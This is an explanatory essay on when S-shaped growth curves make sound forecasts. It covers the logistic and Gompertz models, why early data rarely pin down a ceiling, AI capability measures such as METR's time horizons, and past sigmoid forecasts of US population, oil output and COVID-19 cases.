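# When a sigmoid is a sound forecasting model: bounded and unbounded growth

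## Growth curves and the quantities they describe

A growth curve is a formula for the size of a quantity over time, such as the population of a country, the number of households with a telephone, or the score of the best AI system on a test. A sigmoid, or S-curve, is a growth curve that rises at an increasing rate, then at a decreasing rate, towards a maximum called its ceiling. Forecasters use growth curves for trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies of this kind and found that growth curves had stayed popular over the previous decade. They also note that a forecast is only as good as the choice of curve.

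Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for several years, and a forecaster has to estimate its value ten years from now. One curve through the data keeps doubling, another soon flattens, and others slow down but keep growing. All of them may fit the past data about equally well, so to choose between them the forecaster also has to ask what kind of quantity it is and what would make it stop growing.

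### The exponential, the logistic and the Gompertz curve

The simplest assumption is that a quantity grows in proportion to its present size:

dy/dt = ky

Here y is the quantity, t is time and k is the growth rate, so k = 0.05 per year means growth of about 5% a year. The solution is the exponential curve, y = C·exp(kt), where C is the value at time zero. It doubles at fixed intervals of about 0.69/k, has no ceiling, and forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

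Populations cannot do this forever. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, recounts how the Belgian statistician Quetelet saw that careless extrapolation of exponential growth must end in impossible values, and asked his pupil Pierre-François Verhulst to look into the problem. Verhulst added a term for the increasing resistance to growth, and in 1845 he named the resulting curve the logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write its equation as

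dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

where L is the ceiling. The factor (1 − y/L) is the share of the ceiling that remains unfilled. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as y approaches L. This factor is the damping, a term for whatever reduces the growth rate as the quantity rises.

A little algebra gives a formula for y itself. Moving everything that involves y to the left gives dy/(y(1 − y/L)) = k dt, and the left side splits into dy/y + dy/(L − y). Integrating both sides gives

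ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t0)

where t0 is a constant. Solving for y produces the logistic curve:

y = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

The parameter L sets the height at which the curve flattens, and k sets how quickly it gets there. The midpoint t0 is the date at which y reaches L/2, and changing it shifts the whole curve left or right. The midpoint of a logistic curve is also its inflection point, where growth per unit of time peaks and begins to fall. When L = 1, the logarithm of the odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), plots as a straight line against time. The statistician Joseph Berkson named this quantity the logit in 1944.

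While y is small, the logistic curve is very nearly an exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows at 99% of its undamped rate, and at 10% of the ceiling, it grows at 90%. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles yearly at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the logistic curve is at 31 and the pure exponential is at 32. After eight years they are at 204 and 256, and after ten years at 506 and 1,024. The forum post *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic curve up to its midpoint beside an exponential that would be hard to tell from it in noisy data. The ceiling L is therefore hard to estimate from early data.

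The logistic curve is symmetric: the slowdown after the midpoint mirrors the speed-up before it. The Gompertz curve is the best-known sigmoid without this property:

y = L·exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

Benjamin Gompertz devised the Gompertz curve in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) reports that by the 1920s forecasters were applying it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. Growth per unit of time peaks at the curve's inflection point, at 36.8% (1/e) of the ceiling, so most of the rise comes afterward.

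If growth per unit of time peaks when the quantity is at 40, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 80 and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of about 109. Real processes need not follow either curve. *Hyperbolastic growth models* mentions a study of alligators in which the shape of the growth curve varied across treatment groups. More generally, Sandberg and colleagues show that any damping factor that declines from 1 to 0 as the quantity y rises from 0 to its ceiling L produces a sigmoid, provided growth per unit of time has a single peak along the way.

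### Slower growth

A fast-rising trend can continue exponentially, flatten as a sigmoid, or keep rising more slowly with no ceiling in view. People debating such trends usually consider only the first two possibilities. In the third, the doubling time might lengthen from one year to two, or growth might become linear, with the same amount added each year. The quantity might also follow a power law, growing like the square or cube of elapsed time.

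Epidemiologists have a compact way to write most of this down. The generalized-growth model, which *Is it growing exponentially fast?* applies to the early phase of outbreaks, is

dC/dt = rC^p

where C is the cumulative number of cases, r is a positive growth parameter and p lies between 0 and 1. With p = 1 the model is an exponential, and with p = 0 it is a straight line. For values in between, the solution is

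C(t) = (r(1 − p)t + C(0)^(1−p))^(1/(1−p))

which is a power law: p = 1/2 gives growth with the square of time, p = 2/3 with the cube. Ebola is a plausible case, according to the tutorial *GrowthPredict*, because it spreads by close contact and each patient can reach only a limited circle of people.

Dividing the equation by C gives the growth rate as a share of the current level, r·C^(p−1). For p below 1, this rate declines as C rises but never reaches zero at any finite C, so growth continues. In the logistic curve, which is a sigmoid, the corresponding rate is k(1 − y/L), which falls to zero at y = L, so the curve levels off there.

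The difference is easy to underestimate. The curves below show five ways to extend a quantity that now stands at 100 after repeated yearly doublings. Four start out rising by about 69 a year, while the fifth, which has a longer doubling time, starts out rising by about 35.

| Continuation | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 200 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
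| Doubling every two years | 141 | 566 | 3,200 |
| Power law (p = 1/2) | 181 | 747 | 1,994 |
| Straight line | 169 | 447 | 793 |
| Logistic, now at its midpoint (L = 200) | 160 | 200 | 200 |

A forecaster who considers only the top and bottom rows gets two forecasts for year ten that differ by a factor of about 500. Neither is close if growth merely slows.

Logarithmic charts make the mistake easier, because every curve in the table except the steady exponentials bends downwards on them, and a straight line bends so strongly that it can appear to level off. The bend means that percentage growth is falling, which is not evidence of an inflection point. For example, the power law in the table has falling percentage growth, but its yearly additions get larger forever. Even shrinking additions do not guarantee a ceiling, since the logarithm of time adds less each year and still eventually passes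 any number.

Economists disagree about which of two unbounded curves, a straight line or an exponential, describes total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Growth theory normally treats it as exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it grows linearly, with changes of slope in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In his model, the percentage growth rate converges to zero, but living standards keep rising by ever larger steps. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern in the United States, even when their statistical procedure starts out weighted against it. A participant in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* points to a critique according to which exponentials do better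 over the longer run and the line's advantage in recent data comes mostly from assumptions about the errors.

### Bounded and unbounded quantities

A bounded quantity has a maximum that follows from its definition or from a known stock. The percentage of questions a model answers correctly and the percentage of households that own a mobile phone cannot exceed 100. The number of people who have ever caught a disease cannot exceed the population. An unbounded quantity, such as a company's revenue, total factor productivity, or the length of the longest task a machine can finish, has no maximum in its definition.

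If a bounded quantity keeps growing, its curve must flatten to some extent, and the forecaster knows something about L before looking at the data. How much varies by case, because the quantity's maximum is only an upper limit on L. In the simplest model of an epidemic, which Sandberg and colleagues use as their example, herd immunity arrives once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease, where R0 is the number of people each patient infects at the outset. With R0 = 2, that is half the population. The forecaster knows even less about L when the limit is a finite stock of unknown size. Extractable oil surely has a limit, but without a figure for it, the forecaster must estimate L from the curve.

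Quantities with no upper limit in their definition may also stop growing, for physical or economic reasons. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling for such a quantity has to justify it by those reasons.

Benchmark accuracy is a bounded measure of AI progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, and accuracy is the percentage a model gets right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%. As top scores approach 100%, the test stops separating the best models, which is called benchmark saturation. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that individual benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly, which makes it hard to compare models of very different ability.

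Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR instead measure a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of these and ran AI models on the same tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The time horizon has no upper limit by definition, and Kwa and colleagues remark that a system able to do every task that human experts can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. The test suite limits how long a horizon can be measured in practice, since measuring a long one takes many long tasks, which are expensive to build and time.

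### Three uses of the same shape

S-shaped curves have three roles in this field, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion about one role to another. Cramer notes that the meaning of the logistic function depends on what its variables stand for.

In METR's method the curve relates success to task difficulty. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit

p = σ(β(log h − log d))

where p is the probability of success, d is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets the steepness. The symbol σ stands for the standard logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). When d equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. So a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes might manage 80% at 20 minutes, and the symmetry of the curve then puts its success rate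 on 500-minute tasks at 20%. The curve describes one model, and no dates enter into it.

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing, uses a sigmoid to relate scores to latent ability, which the analyst infers from the items a test-taker solves. In its standard form, the probability of solving an item is σ(β(η − α)), where η is ability and α is the item's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues used this structure but based difficulty on human completion times instead of estimating it from the answers, as is usual. Plotted against ability, the probability of solving an item flattens near 1, and a test score flattens as models solve nearly all the items. The ability scale has no upper limit, and here too neither axis of the plot is time.

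Only a curve that plots a quantity against calendar time is a forecast. It requires the extra claim that some damping will grow as the quantity rises, until growth stops. A good logistic fit in the other two roles is not evidence for that claim.

Statisticians ran into a version of this confusion long before AI. Berkson promoted the logistic curve for experiments that relate the dose of a poison to the probability of death, and in 1951 he tried to justify it by analogy with self-reinforcing chemical reactions. Cramer reports that the argument was unconvincing because it deals with a process over time and a dose-response curve does not. Readers of METR's paper could make the opposite mistake. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, then separately fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release dates, so the trend over time is exponential. Kwa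 and colleagues considered a logistic curve for the second step but decided against it because its early part looks so much like an exponential and their data showed no sign of levelling off.

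## What early data can show about a ceiling

When a quantity has no known maximum, anyone who fits a sigmoid to it has to estimate the ceiling from the data, usually early data, because a forecast is of little use once growth has stopped. Measurement error can ruin the estimate even if the formula is right. If the formula is only a guess, the estimate can be badly wrong even with perfect measurements.

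### The right formula and small errors

Take again the quantity that starts at 1 and doubles each period at first, and add a second logistic curve with a ceiling of 100:

| Periods | No ceiling | L = 1,000 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are only 6% apart. After ten periods, they differ by a factor of more than five, but by then the lower curve has almost finished growing.

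With exact measurements the first few periods would be plenty. A logistic curve has three parameters, and Sandberg and colleagues note that three noise-free values determine them. The reciprocal of a logistic curve is a constant, 1/L, plus a decaying exponential. So if z1, z2 and z3 are the reciprocals of three equally spaced values,

1/L = (z1·z3 − z2²)/(z1 + z3 − 2·z2)

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 has the values 1, 1.980 and 3.883 at periods 0, 1 and 2. The formula for calculating the ceiling from these three values returns 100. It returns 33 if the last measurement is 2% too low, and a negative number if the last measurement is 2% too high. A negative result means that no logistic curve with a positive ceiling passes through the three points.

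An uncertain growth rate makes a ceiling even harder to detect, because a slightly lower rate can affect early data in nearly the same way as a ceiling. A pure exponential that grows by 95.5% per period, instead of 100%, stays within 2% of the logistic curve with L = 100 for the first three periods. After ten periods, the exponential is above 800 and the logistic curve is at 91.

Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability, which is whether the available data can determine a parameter's value. *Think before you fit* (2025), a review of modelling in systems biology, separates structural identifiability (whether one could learn the parameter in principle) from practical identifiability (whether one can learn it from the data at hand). The first few points of a logistic curve determine its ceiling in principle but barely constrain it in practice.

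### Early data inform the growth rate, late data the ceiling

Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Algorithms and Figures from Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, trace such failures to compensation, where a change in one parameter offsets a change in another. For sigmoid growth, they computed a version of the Fisher information, which measures how tightly data could constrain each parameter. Sandberg and colleagues report that, by this measure, early data are sensitive to the growth rate k and largely insensitive to the ceiling L, and that this reverses past the inflection point.

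The L = 100 curve shows the same pattern. The table gives the change in its level when either parameter is 10% higher.

| Periods | k 10% higher | L 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +21% | +0.6% |
| 10 | +4.6% | +9.0% |
| 15 | +0.2% | +10% |

Biologists who grow cells in dishes have the same difficulty. According to *Optimal Quantification of Contact Inhibition in Cell Populations*, standard experiments concentrate on early growth at low density, and these data are not enough to measure how crowding limits the population. Experimenters can at least collect later data by letting the cells grow until they fill the dish.

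Simulations show roughly how late the data must run to estimate the ceiling. Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, drew 16 points at random times from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. His software failed to find a best fit when the points came from times −5 to −2, and again when they ran up to the midpoint. With data up to time 2, when the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to time 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they still ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

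Adding more points narrowed these ranges, but the fits that had failed still failed. A reader of Cook's post fitted 10,000 observations from the early tail with a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and updates it using the data. The estimated growth rate was between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling was still poorly determined.

Sandberg and colleagues ran their own Bayesian simulation on the same curve with the same noise. They used five points, at times −5 to −1, and repeated this 500 times. When the growth rate was unknown, the estimates of L averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the estimates averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The second average is closer to the true value of 1, so they conclude that knowing the underlying dynamics improves the estimate.

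That conclusion is probably right in general, but the simulation supports it only weakly. The prior for L was uniform between 0 and 2, so an analyst who ignored the data would have estimated exactly 1. The curve's true levels at the first three points are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, all smaller than the noise. If the standard deviations describe the spread across repeats, the root-mean-square error is 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. Knowing the growth rate therefore removed most of the average bias but did not make the typical estimate more accurate. Sandberg and colleagues themselves warn that the uncertainty in any one trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

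### When nobody knows the form of the damping

So far the forecaster has known that the curve is logistic. To drop that assumption, Sandberg and colleagues write the growth equation as

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y

where H(y) is the general damping factor from the previous section, written as a function of y. For the logistic curve it is the straight line 1 − y/L. They also prove a converse: every sigmoid, under a fairly broad definition, comes from some H of this kind. Estimating the ceiling therefore means finding the point where H hits zero. Early data, however, carry direct information about H only at the levels that y has already reached.

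One of their examples makes the gap as wide as it can be. Let

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Below L/2, the expression 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H equals 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above L/2, damping begins and the quantity follows a logistic curve with twice the original growth rate. With this H, the earlier quantity that starts at 1 and doubles each period reaches exactly 8 after three periods, whether the ceiling is 100, 1,000 or a billion. After ten periods it is at 99.8 with a ceiling of 100, at about 807 with a ceiling of 1,000, and at 1,024 with a ceiling of a billion. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below L/2 would not show which ceiling is correct, so L is not even structurally identifiable from them.

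A real process is unlikely to have a corner this sharp, but damping can easily be invisible at first if the people or things that grow early differ from those that come later. Sandberg and colleagues simulate two epidemics in a population where one group makes up 10% and the other 90%. In the first epidemic, 80% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group are immune. In the second, nobody in the larger group is immune, but its members take ten days to become infectious instead of one, and 10% of the smaller group is immune. The two case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge widely. Something similar can happen with new technologies, where the first sales go to enthusiasts and the ceiling depends mostly on everyone else.

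Data up to the inflection point don't determine the ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues plot four curves that are identical up to an inflection at y = 0.5 and then diverge because H falls with a different slope in each: −1, −1.5, −2 or −3. H is 0.5 at the inflection, so it reaches zero at ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67 respectively. A logistic fit to the data up to the inflection would give a ceiling of 1 for all four.

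A logistic curve is simple and gives a definite estimate, but the estimate is definite because the shape of the curve is assumed. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, simulated cell populations with H(y) = 1 − (y/L)² and fitted logistic curves to them. The fits were excellent and the growth rate estimates were precise, but the estimates depended on how many cells the population started with, and their error ranges excluded the true value.

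In a further test, Browning and colleagues simulated a dish with a strip of cells scraped from the middle and recorded only the average density. The true growth rate was 1 per day. With five measurements at each time point, the logistic fit gave an estimate of 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.70. With 200 measurements, the estimate was 0.69 and the interval was less than 0.01 wide, so more data narrowed the interval around a wrong value. When they let the data determine the shape of H, assuming beforehand only that it was smooth and logistic on average, the estimate from 200 measurements was 1.00, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.05.

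These experiments test the growth rate, but the same problem applies to estimating a ceiling from early data. Browning and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect data from a crowded dish to contain information about growth in a sparse one. Likewise, we can't expect to learn how crowding affects growth from a sparse dish unless the formula links the two.

### Why the fit puts the ceiling just overhead

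Sandberg and colleagues find that sigmoids fitted to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling, L, at around twice the current value. For a logistic curve, these are the same error because the inflection point lies at L/2. Early estimates of L are therefore often biased as well as uncertain. The researchers simulated an epidemic whose true inflection point came at about day 20 and refitted a logistic curve as the data arrived. Until day 20 or so, the estimated inflection point moved forward with the date of the forecast.

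Sandberg and colleagues have little sympathy for S-curve forecasting, but Modis (2007), who regards logistic growth as a natural law, reports the same bias. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, he counts between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits over 22 years, plus 40,000 in a simulation study with Alain Debecker. He warns that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse.

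Selection may be part of the reason. In the three-point example above, a 2% error produced a ceiling of 33 in one direction and no ceiling in the other. Analysts publish the ceilings they find, but they may discard fits whose ceiling goes to infinity, or that fail to converge as Cook's did, because these look like technical faults.

A logistic fit can give a ceiling even when growth is slowing without approaching one. The growth rate as a share of the current level is k·H(y), which for a logistic curve falls in a straight line as y rises. Fitting a logistic curve to clean data therefore amounts to drawing a line through the observed growth rates and extending it to zero, and the level at which it reaches zero is the fitted ceiling.

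Now take the generalized-growth model, dC/dt = rC^p, with p below 1 and therefore no ceiling. Its growth rate, r·C^(p−1), falls steeply at first and then ever more gently. A straight line that touches it at the current level C hits zero at

L = C(2 − p)/(1 − p)

For linear growth (p = 0), the fitted ceiling is 2C, twice the current value, and the logistic curve has its inflection point at the present. For growth with the square of time (p = 1/2) the ceiling is 3C, and for growth with the cube (p = 2/3) it is 4C. None of these ceilings is real, because all three kinds of growth are unbounded. A fit that also includes older data, from when the growth rate was falling faster, will tend to put the ceiling even lower.

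In the formula, a spurious ceiling rises in proportion to C, so an estimate that climbs each year when a forecaster refits the curve is a warning sign. An estimate that stays about the same while the quantity grows is better evidence of a real ceiling, though far from proof.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless damping sets in quickly at low levels, in which case they would treat it as an upper bound. With clean data, the straight-line picture gives the opposite rule. If damping sets in early and then eases, the line reaches zero too soon and the estimate is too low. If damping stays weak at first and then strengthens sharply, as with the min function above, the estimate is too high. Without knowing how damping behaves beyond the data, a forecaster can't safely treat the estimate as a bound in either direction.

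### Visible slowing

A slowdown in the data is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks, because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight. Between 1/k before the midpoint and 1/k after it, the curve rises from 27% to 73% of the ceiling L, yet it differs from its tangent at the midpoint by less than 2% of L.

Over this stretch, the logistic curve's proportional growth rate falls from 73% of k to 27% of k, a drop of almost two-thirds. The straight line's proportional growth rate falls by nearly the same proportion, even though the line has no ceiling. The two diverge soon afterwards. At 3/k past the midpoint, the logistic curve is at 95% of L, while the straight line is at 125% of L and still rising.

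A fall in the amount added per period would distinguish them, but it comes late. At 1/k past the midpoint, growth per unit of time is still 79% of its peak, and moderate noise can hide a 21% decline. Even a clear decline is only evidence that the inflection point has passed. The ceiling still depends on the shape of the damping, as the four curves with a shared inflection showed.

### Why a good fit doesn't pick the right curve

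A forecaster who tries many curves and keeps the one that fits best may not find the right model. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 models from the technological forecasting literature and sorted them into three classes by the timing of the inflection point. They then simulated data sets from known processes and tested whether measures of fit and stability could identify the right model. It was easier to identify a class of possible models than the best one. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Meade and Islam conclude that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

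A more recent study of tumour growth had a similar result. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2023) generated 22 daily measurements of a tumour's radius from a four-parameter model, then fitted a range of models with two to eight parameters. The fitted curves were indistinguishable by eye. They also compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, but at realistic noise levels they could rule out only the most complicated model.

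Fit measures how well a curve matches past data, but the rival curves differ mainly in their forecasts. Meade and Islam responded by combining the forecasts of several models, and the combinations tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts. Averaging hedges against choosing the wrong model, but if every model in the average has a ceiling, the average has one too.

### Remedies and their limits

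The simplest remedy Sandberg and colleagues consider is to avoid forecasting with sigmoids fitted to time series. They call this principled but perhaps too pure, since businesses and governments have to act before the evidence is conclusive. Their other suggestions all either bring in information from outside the data or correct for the known bias.

Modis corrects for the bias by fitting the same data several times with different weights on the points and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling. That fit usually weights recent points heavily, which is sensible because they carry the most information about damping. The method also relies on judgment, as he admits, and can only choose among ceilings. His own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates used this correction and was still 18% too low ten years later.

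Modis replies that 18% was within the expected error. His simulations with Debecker give an error of ±20% on the ceiling, at 95% confidence, when the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%. These results look much more encouraging than Cook's, but they assume that growth is logistic. The share of the curve covered also depends on the estimated ceiling, so someone whose fit wrongly puts the ceiling at twice the current value will believe that the data cover half the curve.

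The same circularity affects Tátrai and Várallyay's rule of thumb, from a 2020 paper on COVID-19, that a logistic forecast becomes reliable once y exceeds L/3. A fit that puts the ceiling at twice the current value has y at L/2, so it passes automatically. Sandberg and colleagues note that Tátrai and Várallyay badly underestimated L in that paper, and they would consider trusting the rule only where independent evidence fixes the ceiling.

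When the product H(y)·y is symmetric around its peak, the second half of the curve mirrors the first, and the ceiling L is twice the level at the inflection point. A forecaster can then estimate L once the inflection has passed. But the assumption of symmetry has to rest on knowledge of the process, because the half of the curve that would confirm it hasn't happened yet. For the Gompertz curve, which is asymmetric, doubling the level at the inflection point gives a ceiling 26% too low.

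Knowing the growth rate k leaves less room for errors in k and L to offset each other, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the damping function. In the min example, a forecaster can know k exactly and still learn nothing about L from early data.

The remaining remedy, an independently known ceiling, is by far the strongest because it supplies the parameter that early data do not. The timing is still uncertain. Suppose a quantity has reached 20% of a known ceiling and would double every period without damping. It reaches 90% of the ceiling in 5.2 periods if the damping is logistic, but in 2.9 if the damping follows the min function.

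## The record of S-curve forecasts outside AI

Forecasters have been fitting sigmoids to populations, oil production and epidemics for about a century, and many of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Some forecasters estimated the ceiling from the data they were fitting, while others took it from independent evidence. Comparing the two groups' results gives some idea of whether an independently known ceiling improves forecasts.

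### The population of the United States

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses of 1790 to 1910 in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (1920). Their ceiling of 197 million people came entirely from the fit. It was 2.1 times the 92 million counted in the latest census, and the curve's midpoint fell in 1914, four years after the last data point. Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted logistic curves to the early part of a simulated epidemic.

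The table compares the curve with later counts, in millions, for the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. The straight line adds 16 million people per decade, which was the increase between 1900 and 1910.

| Year | Logistic, data to 1910 | Logistic, data to 1940 | Straight line | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107 | – | 108 | 106 |
| 1930 | 122 | – | 124 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | – | 140 | 131 |
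| 1950 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 153 | 172 | 178 |
| 1970 | 168 | 160 | 188 | 202 |
| 2000 | 185 | 174 | 236 | 280 |
| 2020 | 190 | 179 | 268 | 329 |

The logistic values come from *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940). The counts from 1950 on come from a Census Bureau table, the State of New Jersey's *population change data table*.

The forecast was very good for forty years. It was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930, 3.7% too high in 1940 and about 1% too low in 1950. It then failed badly, as the population passed the forecast ceiling in the 1960s and was 67% above it by 2020.

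Updating the curve made its forecast worse. Pearl and colleagues refitted it to all the censuses through 1940, and the ceiling fell to 184 million because the population had grown by only 7% in the 1930s. Growth then recovered to 14% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s.

The straight line was less accurate than the original logistic curve up to 1950 and more accurate afterwards. An exponential at the 1900–1910 growth rate would have been far less accurate than either, giving about 750 million people in 2020. Pearl and Reed were right that exponential growth would not last, but they were wrong to infer a ceiling from the slowdown.

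In their defence, they had repeatedly said that the curve would hold only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the conditions for growth. The caveat is sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to use. Nobody in 1920 could know whether the conditions would change, and anyone can excuse a miss afterwards by saying that the conditions changed.

Pearl's forecast for the whole world did no better. When there were about 2.1 billion people, Time's *Flattened Population* reported that his curve would flatten out at 2.6 billion some 160 years later. The population is now more than three times that predicted limit. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Pearl and others predicted a succession of ceilings for humanity, and the population passed each one without pause. The previous section listed a ceiling that rises whenever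 forecasters refit the curve as a warning sign.

### Oil production

Oil looks like a better candidate for a sigmoid, because the ground contains a finite amount of it. The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast American oil production with a bell-shaped curve in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956). When yearly production follows a bell curve, cumulative production follows a sigmoid. The sigmoid's ceiling L is the area under the bell, which is all the oil that producers will ever extract. If the sigmoid is logistic, yearly production peaks when producers have extracted half of L.

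Hubbert took L from outside the production data, using two totals, 150 and 200 billion barrels. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* attributes both to estimates by Pratt and Weeks, but AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* reports that Hubbert added the last 50 billion arbitrarily to allow for better technology. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) reports that the two totals put the peak between 1965 and 1970.

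Production did peak in 1970, and then it declined. The peak was a little higher than forecast, at 3.5 billion barrels a year rather than the 3 billion that the higher total implied. But Hubbert had forecast the turning point 14 years ahead, and that made him famous.

The correct date was weaker evidence for his estimate of the total, L, than it seemed. Raising L by a third, or 50 billion barrels, delayed the forecast peak by only about five years, because rapidly growing production soon uses up the extra oil. A rough guess at L was therefore enough to get the date about right.

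The later reversal came from hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which let producers extract oil from shale. Theodore Modis, the defender of logistic forecasting discussed in the previous section, fitted a logistic curve to cumulative American production up to 2008. By then the data covered 80% of the curve, and he found that yearly production had closely followed the corresponding bell curve. His *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024, first published in 2019) shows production rising steeply above the bell curve after 2008. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) puts output in 2025 at a record 13.7 million barrels a day, or about 5 billion barrels a year, over 40% more than in 1970.

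Modis calls shale oil a "mutation" and gives it its own logistic curve. Conventional production still fits the old curve very well. This is a fair defence of the curve as a description of conventional oil, but it would not have helped anyone who used the curve in 2007 to forecast American oil production.

His 2018 forecast for shale oil can now be checked. He estimated that the data covered 30% of the new curve, that its midpoint would come in February 2021, and that its ceiling was uncertain by 30% either way. He forecast that conventional and shale oil production would total 2.9 billion barrels in 2025, but actual production was about 70% higher. If conventional oil had matched his forecast exactly, shale production would have been twice what he forecast. In this case, the ceiling came from fitting the curve to the data. Cumulative shale production has probably not reached that ceiling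 yet, but the ceiling looks too low because the curve had yearly shale output falling by about a third between 2020 and 2025, while total American output rose to a record.

Forecasts of world oil production have been wrong for longer. Hubbert expected the global peak between 1985 and 2000, and Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later papers announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising. They note that not all of these forecasts fitted a sigmoid directly. The forecasters had plenty of data and a good reason to expect a ceiling, which is more than most users of S-curves have. But they lacked a reliable figure for the ceiling, L, because the amount of extractable oil depends on technology and prices as well as geology.

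### COVID-19 cases

The population limits the number of COVID-19 cases, but this limit was of little use to forecasters in 2020, who wanted to know whether the epidemic would stop long before reaching it. Many estimated the final number of cases from the early ones. For example, *Measuring the worldwide spread of COVID-19 using a comprehensive modeling method* models each country's cases with a logistic curve that starts from the hundredth confirmed case, and estimates the ceiling by least squares.

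Sandberg and colleagues mention a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used more sophisticated methods. It predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, less than 0.2% of the world's population. By the time they wrote in 2021, there had already been at least ten times as many infections. They also describe a data scientist who fitted American cases in April 2020 and reported on his blog that the fit was excellent at first but later got worse.

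Sigmoids did fit the Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect. Those outbreaks had already flattened, so the data contained the ceiling.

Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error came from governments and from second and third waves that the models left out. But later waves are also a reason to doubt the curve itself. In a logistic model, growth slows because many people have already caught the disease, so the slowdown is permanent. If growth slows because people are staying at home, it can speed up again when they go out. The case counts look similar either way, and a logistic fit treats the end of the wave as the end of the epidemic.

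### Expected plateaus that did not arrive

Forecasters can also predict a plateau too early without fitting a sigmoid. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples. In its *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (which the post wrongly calls the "World Energy Organization") projected year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that birth rates in countries where they were falling would soon decline more slowly, but they kept falling at about the same pace.

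The energy agency uses scenarios, which show what would follow from a given set of policies, and a scenario limited to existing policies may leave out much of the future growth. The UN uses demographic models with assumptions about how fertility behaves after a long decline. Since neither agency was extrapolating a logistic curve, these cases aren't evidence about the accuracy of logistic fits. They suggest that the same error can come from judgement or from a model's assumptions, and that replacing a fitted curve with a more elaborate model doesn't necessarily remove it.

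According to the post, South Korea's fertility decline may have ended last year. If so, the forecasters who expected it to end were right about the shape of the curve but wrong about the date, which is what mattered for most practical purposes.

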